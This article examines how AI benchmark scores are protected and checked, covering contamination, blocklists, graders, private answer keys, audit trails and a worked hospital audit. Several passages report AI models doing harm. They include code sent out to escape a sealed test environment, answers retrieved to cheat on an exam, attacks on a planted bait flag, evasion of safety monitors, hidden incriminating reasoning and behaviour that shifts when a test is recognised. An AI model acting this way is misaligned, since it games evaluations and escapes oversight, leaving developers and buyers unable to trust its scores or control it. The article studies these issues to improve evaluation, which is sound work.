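Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with web search and other tools, and 60.9% without them. Answers to the exam are scattered across the web, so Anthropic blocked more than 70 sites and pages, which it lists in its September 2026 card for the model. They include Hugging Face and several copies of it, web archives, code search engines and a translation service that can display other sites' pages. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed every transcript for signs that Fable 5.1 had retrieved an answer, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong.

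Anthropic also restricted the tool that opens web pages. Its internal tests had shown that a model free to enter any address could send its own code to public web services, which would run the code outside the company's sealed-off environment. That code could then request any page. The tool now opens only links that have already appeared in search results or on pages the model has read.

The card doesn't give the number of cases the transcript review caught on this exam, so readers can't tell how well the blocklist worked. Anthropic did give a number in an earlier correction, reporting in February 2026 that an improved check had found three more cases of cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same exam, which lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

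Anthropic disclosed that one of its models may have trained on the source material for a mathematics test, but it hadn't checked for overlap. The test comes from MathArena, a project that makes new problems every month from the abstracts of recent research papers. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 91.3% on the problems from June 2026, and its training data also run up to June. Anthropic wrote that "some contamination cannot be ruled out". Mythos's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 86.7%, amounts to about two of the 49 problems, so a few leaked abstracts could explain it.

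Anthropic has looked for memorised answers in the model's output on coding tests. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how a Claude model compared each SWE-bench solution with the official fix and rated the signs of memorisation from 0 to 1. This should catch copied code but could easily miss a smaller leak, such as a remembered function name that a narrow test requires.

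Private tests are useful when a developer is wrong about what it trained a model on. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had trained the model on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The reported scores came from ARC Prize's semi-private set, so the model hadn't simply memorised those answers, although practice on similar puzzles may have helped.

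### Repairs and graders

Developers also correct other people's tests before using them. CritPt is a set of 71 research-level physics problems. Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 of the problem statements (44%) because they were ambiguous, incomplete or had typos, and then reported results on this internal version. The corrections may well be good, but an outsider who has only the original can't check them or reproduce the score.

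Anthropic's handling of ProgramBench is easier to follow. A model has to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation, and hidden tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. Anthropic ran the original programs through the hidden tests and dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original passed less than 90% of the tests. On the other tasks, it counted only the tests the original passed. Anyone with the test files could repeat this check.

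The grader is often another Claude model. Claude Opus 4.6 marked Humanity's Last Exam, and Claude Opus 4.8 marked the physics problems. Favouritism is less likely when the grader only has to compare a short answer with the key, but it is a bigger worry for long reports. On DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 in place of the original grader, Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available. The card cites evidence from DRACO's makers that changing the grader can move scores by 10–25 points without changing the systems' ranking, a shift large enough to matter to a buyer with a pass mark.

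### Tests that companies write for themselves

OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from the kinds of conversations people have with its models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these tests, called Production Benchmarks, as difficult examples chosen because earlier models hadn't handled them well. In that description, OpenAI doesn't say who can see the items, how it keeps them out of training, or whether anyone outside has re-marked a sample. The most important omission is how it keeps the items out of training, because conversations with users are also an obvious source of training data.

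The card is more specific about *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous help. AI attackers wrote the prompts for a fixed set of tests, and half of each test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. OpenAI also wrote two tests of whether a model respects restrictions after GPT-6 Astra finished training. A dated hash from an outside body would let others confirm that order.

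Another test uses a planted answer as bait. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in the surrounding test software, which was off limits to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task in 1.3% of attempts. Other evaluators could similarly place a false answer file somewhere off limits and record every attempt to open it.

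OpenAI cautions that a score of zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about other situations. OpenAI also reports in its card that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers tell it to. Anthropic reports a similar ability in Mythos 5.1. These findings are another reason to keep a separate record of what a model does.

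Neither company shows clearly how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal signals and, in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader can't adjust a safety score without knowing the direction of the error.

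Both companies publish corrections. In September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. It also warns readers not to compare the new safety scores with those in older cards, since the tests and graders have changed.

### Tests that outsiders hold

Anthropic ran most of Fable 5.1's tests itself but took some scores from outside bodies that keep their questions private. One of these scores, on the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, can be compared with a score on public tasks as a rough check for leaks. The tasks are the kind of work a junior lawyer does, and a model succeeds on a task only if its work meets every criterion. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 19.1% of the public tasks and on 16.7% of 120 held-out tasks run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

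A leak of the public tasks would produce a gap in that direction. But with 120 tasks the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and the two testers used different software and settings. The model also met a slightly larger share of the individual criteria on the held-out tasks (93.3% versus 90.8%). The comparison therefore shows no clear sign of a leak, but it is too imprecise to detect a small one.

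Outside testers sometimes can't be sure which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If a tester doesn't notice the switch, the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

Rules on data storage can also obstruct evaluations. A comment in *Claude Opus 5*, a forum thread started by alvis, attributes a missing ARC-AGI score for Fable 5 to Anthropic's requirement to keep that model's data for 30 days. A forum comment is weak evidence, but the conflict it describes is real, because a custodian wants the developer to delete the prompts, while a developer worried about misuse wants to keep them. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot avoided this problem by hiding the prompts from the developer.

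Government institutes and independent evaluators also run their own tests. METR's results for Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model is well below the company's human researchers. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Claude Opus 4.6. NIST's AITE programme will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

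The table compares how several custodians work. "Not stated" means that the developer's description of the test doesn't say.

| Test | Who holds the key | Who else can see it | Protection against leaks | When items change | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's life-science tests | Anthropic or a partner | Not stated | Limits on web access | Between system cards, with no stated schedule | Short descriptions and scores |
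| OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Over time, with no stated schedule | Scores and corrections |
| ARC-AGI | ARC Prize | Developers could record the semi-private puzzles | Private puzzles stay offline | With each new version | Public puzzles and verified scores |
| MathArena's research problems | MathArena | Anyone can read the source papers | New problems | Monthly | Leaderboard |
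| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | OpenAI, for most problems | Comparing problems that OpenAI can and can't see | When Epoch AI finds errors | Sample problems, scores and a change log |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Evaluators it works with, such as AVERI | Hidden prompts and an unused reserve | The reserve can replace exposed prompts | Practice prompts |

Epoch AI tells outsiders the most about its answer key, partly because the FrontierMath dispute forced it to explain its contract with OpenAI. The two developers' in-house tests are the hardest to judge, and a buyer who relies on those scores trusts the company on nearly every point.

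### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance on testing AI is voluntary. CAISI released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing what to measure and which tests to use, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI.

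The International Network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), is also advisory. It doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still use an answer key full of errors. For much of what evaluators need to test agents, it refers them to other documents, including the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR.

The European Union's rules have more force. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks them to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods and to document attempts to make them misbehave.

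Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and includes the use of outside evaluators. But a duty to test a model, even with an outside evaluator, doesn't determine who holds the ground-truth data. For now, that depends mainly on contracts between developers and evaluators, so a buyer may learn more by asking for evidence than by asking whether a company complies.

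### An audit trail for every score

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to disclose how people reviewed the test and what they removed, what the hidden tests require that the task doesn't mention, what the custodian did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would report a separate score for any part of the test that is cleaner than the rest. The rule would also apply to companies' internal tests.

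Ganhotra's best example is SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended after giving up on SWE-bench Verified. In July the company had five engineers review each suspicious task in the public part of Pro, concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through lax tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions. OpenAI published its overall finding but not its verdict on each task, so others can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. Anthropic still reports 81.2% for Fable 5.1 on SWE-bench Pro in its September card, and describes the test without mentioning OpenAI's finding.

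Internal tests give readers even less information. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for the previous model. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't give results for other companies' models or say what the test contains or who checked it.

The main objection is that an audit trail can expose the test. If a custodian publishes the undisclosed function name that a narrow test requires, developers can train models to use it. Anthropic's list of blocked sites has a similar drawback, because an agent can use it to find where to look for answers to Humanity's Last Exam.

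Reporting even a second score can reveal part of the answer key. Suppose a custodian reports a model's result on 1,000 items and again on the 990 kept after a review. The difference in correct answers is the number of disputed items, out of ten, that the model got right. After many submissions, a developer could use this to work out the key's answers to those ten items.

This is a good reason to limit who sees the full trail, but not to do without one. A custodian can publish the review method, the number of items removed and the leak checks, since none of these reveals an answer. It can show the item-by-item record to a named outside reader, publish a hash of that record, and release the rest when it retires the test. The objection is weak for a public test such as SWE-bench Pro, because anyone can already read the items. OpenAI's verdicts on the broken tasks would help honest evaluators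 more than cheaters.

### Questions to ask a custodian

Someone judging another body's test can ask for evidence at each stage, even if the custodian has good reasons to withhold the items.

| Stage | Evidence to request | A good answer | What should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Contract terms on access and publication | The evaluator can publish any result without permission | The developer owns the items or can delay a result |
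| Writing the key | Reviewers' independent answers and the rate of disputes | Experts answered before they saw the key, and later checked a sample of passes | Reviewers looked only at items that models failed |
| Locking the key | A dated hash and a log of changes | Outsiders held the hash before the first run | Only the custodian has a copy |
| Running the test | What the developer's servers received and kept | Deletion includes prompts that safety filters flag | The contract promises deletion but has unexplained exceptions |
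| Earlier runs | Every version tested and every score returned | The developer named one version before it saw any final score | The report gives only the best result |
| Training leaks | The search method and the date training ended | The search covers paraphrases, and the report gives the smallest leak it could find | The report says "no evidence of contamination" and gives no method |
| Cheating | The number of transcripts checked and flagged | A program checked them all, and people read the flagged ones and a sample of the rest | The only evidence is the model's own account |
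| Marking | The grader's exact version and a sample re-marked by people | An outsider re-marked both passes and fails | The developer's own model did all the marking |
| Updates | The version used and the reason for each change | The same models took both versions | The key changed just before a favourable result |

The provenance record and the list of earlier runs are the best places to start, because they should already exist, don't reveal any answers, and often show whether the other questions matter.

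### A worked case

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to buy a chatbot. The developer presents an audit in which an independent evaluator sent the system 1,000 harmful requests. The system handled 986 safely, or 98.6%, and the pass mark was 98%. The hospitals ask for the evidence in the table.

The first answers are reassuring. The evaluator owns the test and could have published a bad result. Three experts had agreed on every marking criterion, and a university held a hash of the criteria file before the first run. The hash still matches the file, so nobody has changed the criteria since then.

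The list of earlier runs is less comforting. In the spring, the developer had tried six earlier versions of the chatbot on 400 of the 1,000 items, which the evaluator had picked at random. After each run it received a score for every category of harm. The hospitals ask for the final result in two parts:

| Items | Number | Safe replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the spring | 400 | 400 | 100% |
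| New to the developer | 600 | 586 | 97.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 986 | 98.6% |

All 14 failures are among the new items. If earlier exposure made no difference, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 1,000. The developer may have trained on the old prompts, or kept the versions that scored well on them. The hospitals don't need to know which, because either way the old items no longer show how the system handles requests it hasn't seen. The system falls just short of the pass mark on the new items.

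Next they ask about the marking. A language model from the same developer had graded every reply. The hospitals hire a specialist, who agrees with all 14 fails and re-marks 200 of the 586 passes, chosen at random. Three of those replies turn out to be unsafe. If the same share of all the passes is wrong, about 9 of the 586 are unsafe, and the best estimate of the true rate is

$$\frac{586}{600}\times\left(1-\frac{3}{200}\right) \approx 96.2\%$$

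This estimate is uncertain because there are only 600 new items and the specialist re-marked only 200 replies. Combining the two sources of error gives a margin of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{0.985^2\times\frac{0.977\times0.023}{600}+0.977^2\times\frac{0.015\times0.985}{200}} \approx 2.0$$

percentage points either way. A true rate of 98% is therefore still just possible. The system hasn't clearly failed, but the audit no longer shows that it passed.

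The next step is to run the test again with different items, because the developer has kept copies of most of the new items used in the audit. The evaluator's contract required the developer to delete prompts, except any that its safety filter flagged. Because the test consisted of harmful requests, the filter flagged nearly all of them.

The evaluator has 1,000 reserve items that no model has seen. The hospitals ask it to test the exact version they would buy on these items, once, with people marking every reply. If the system's true rate is 96.2%, it has well under a 1% chance of reaching 98% on 1,000 items. Until the result comes in, the hospitals shouldn't let patients use the chatbot based on the original 98.6%.
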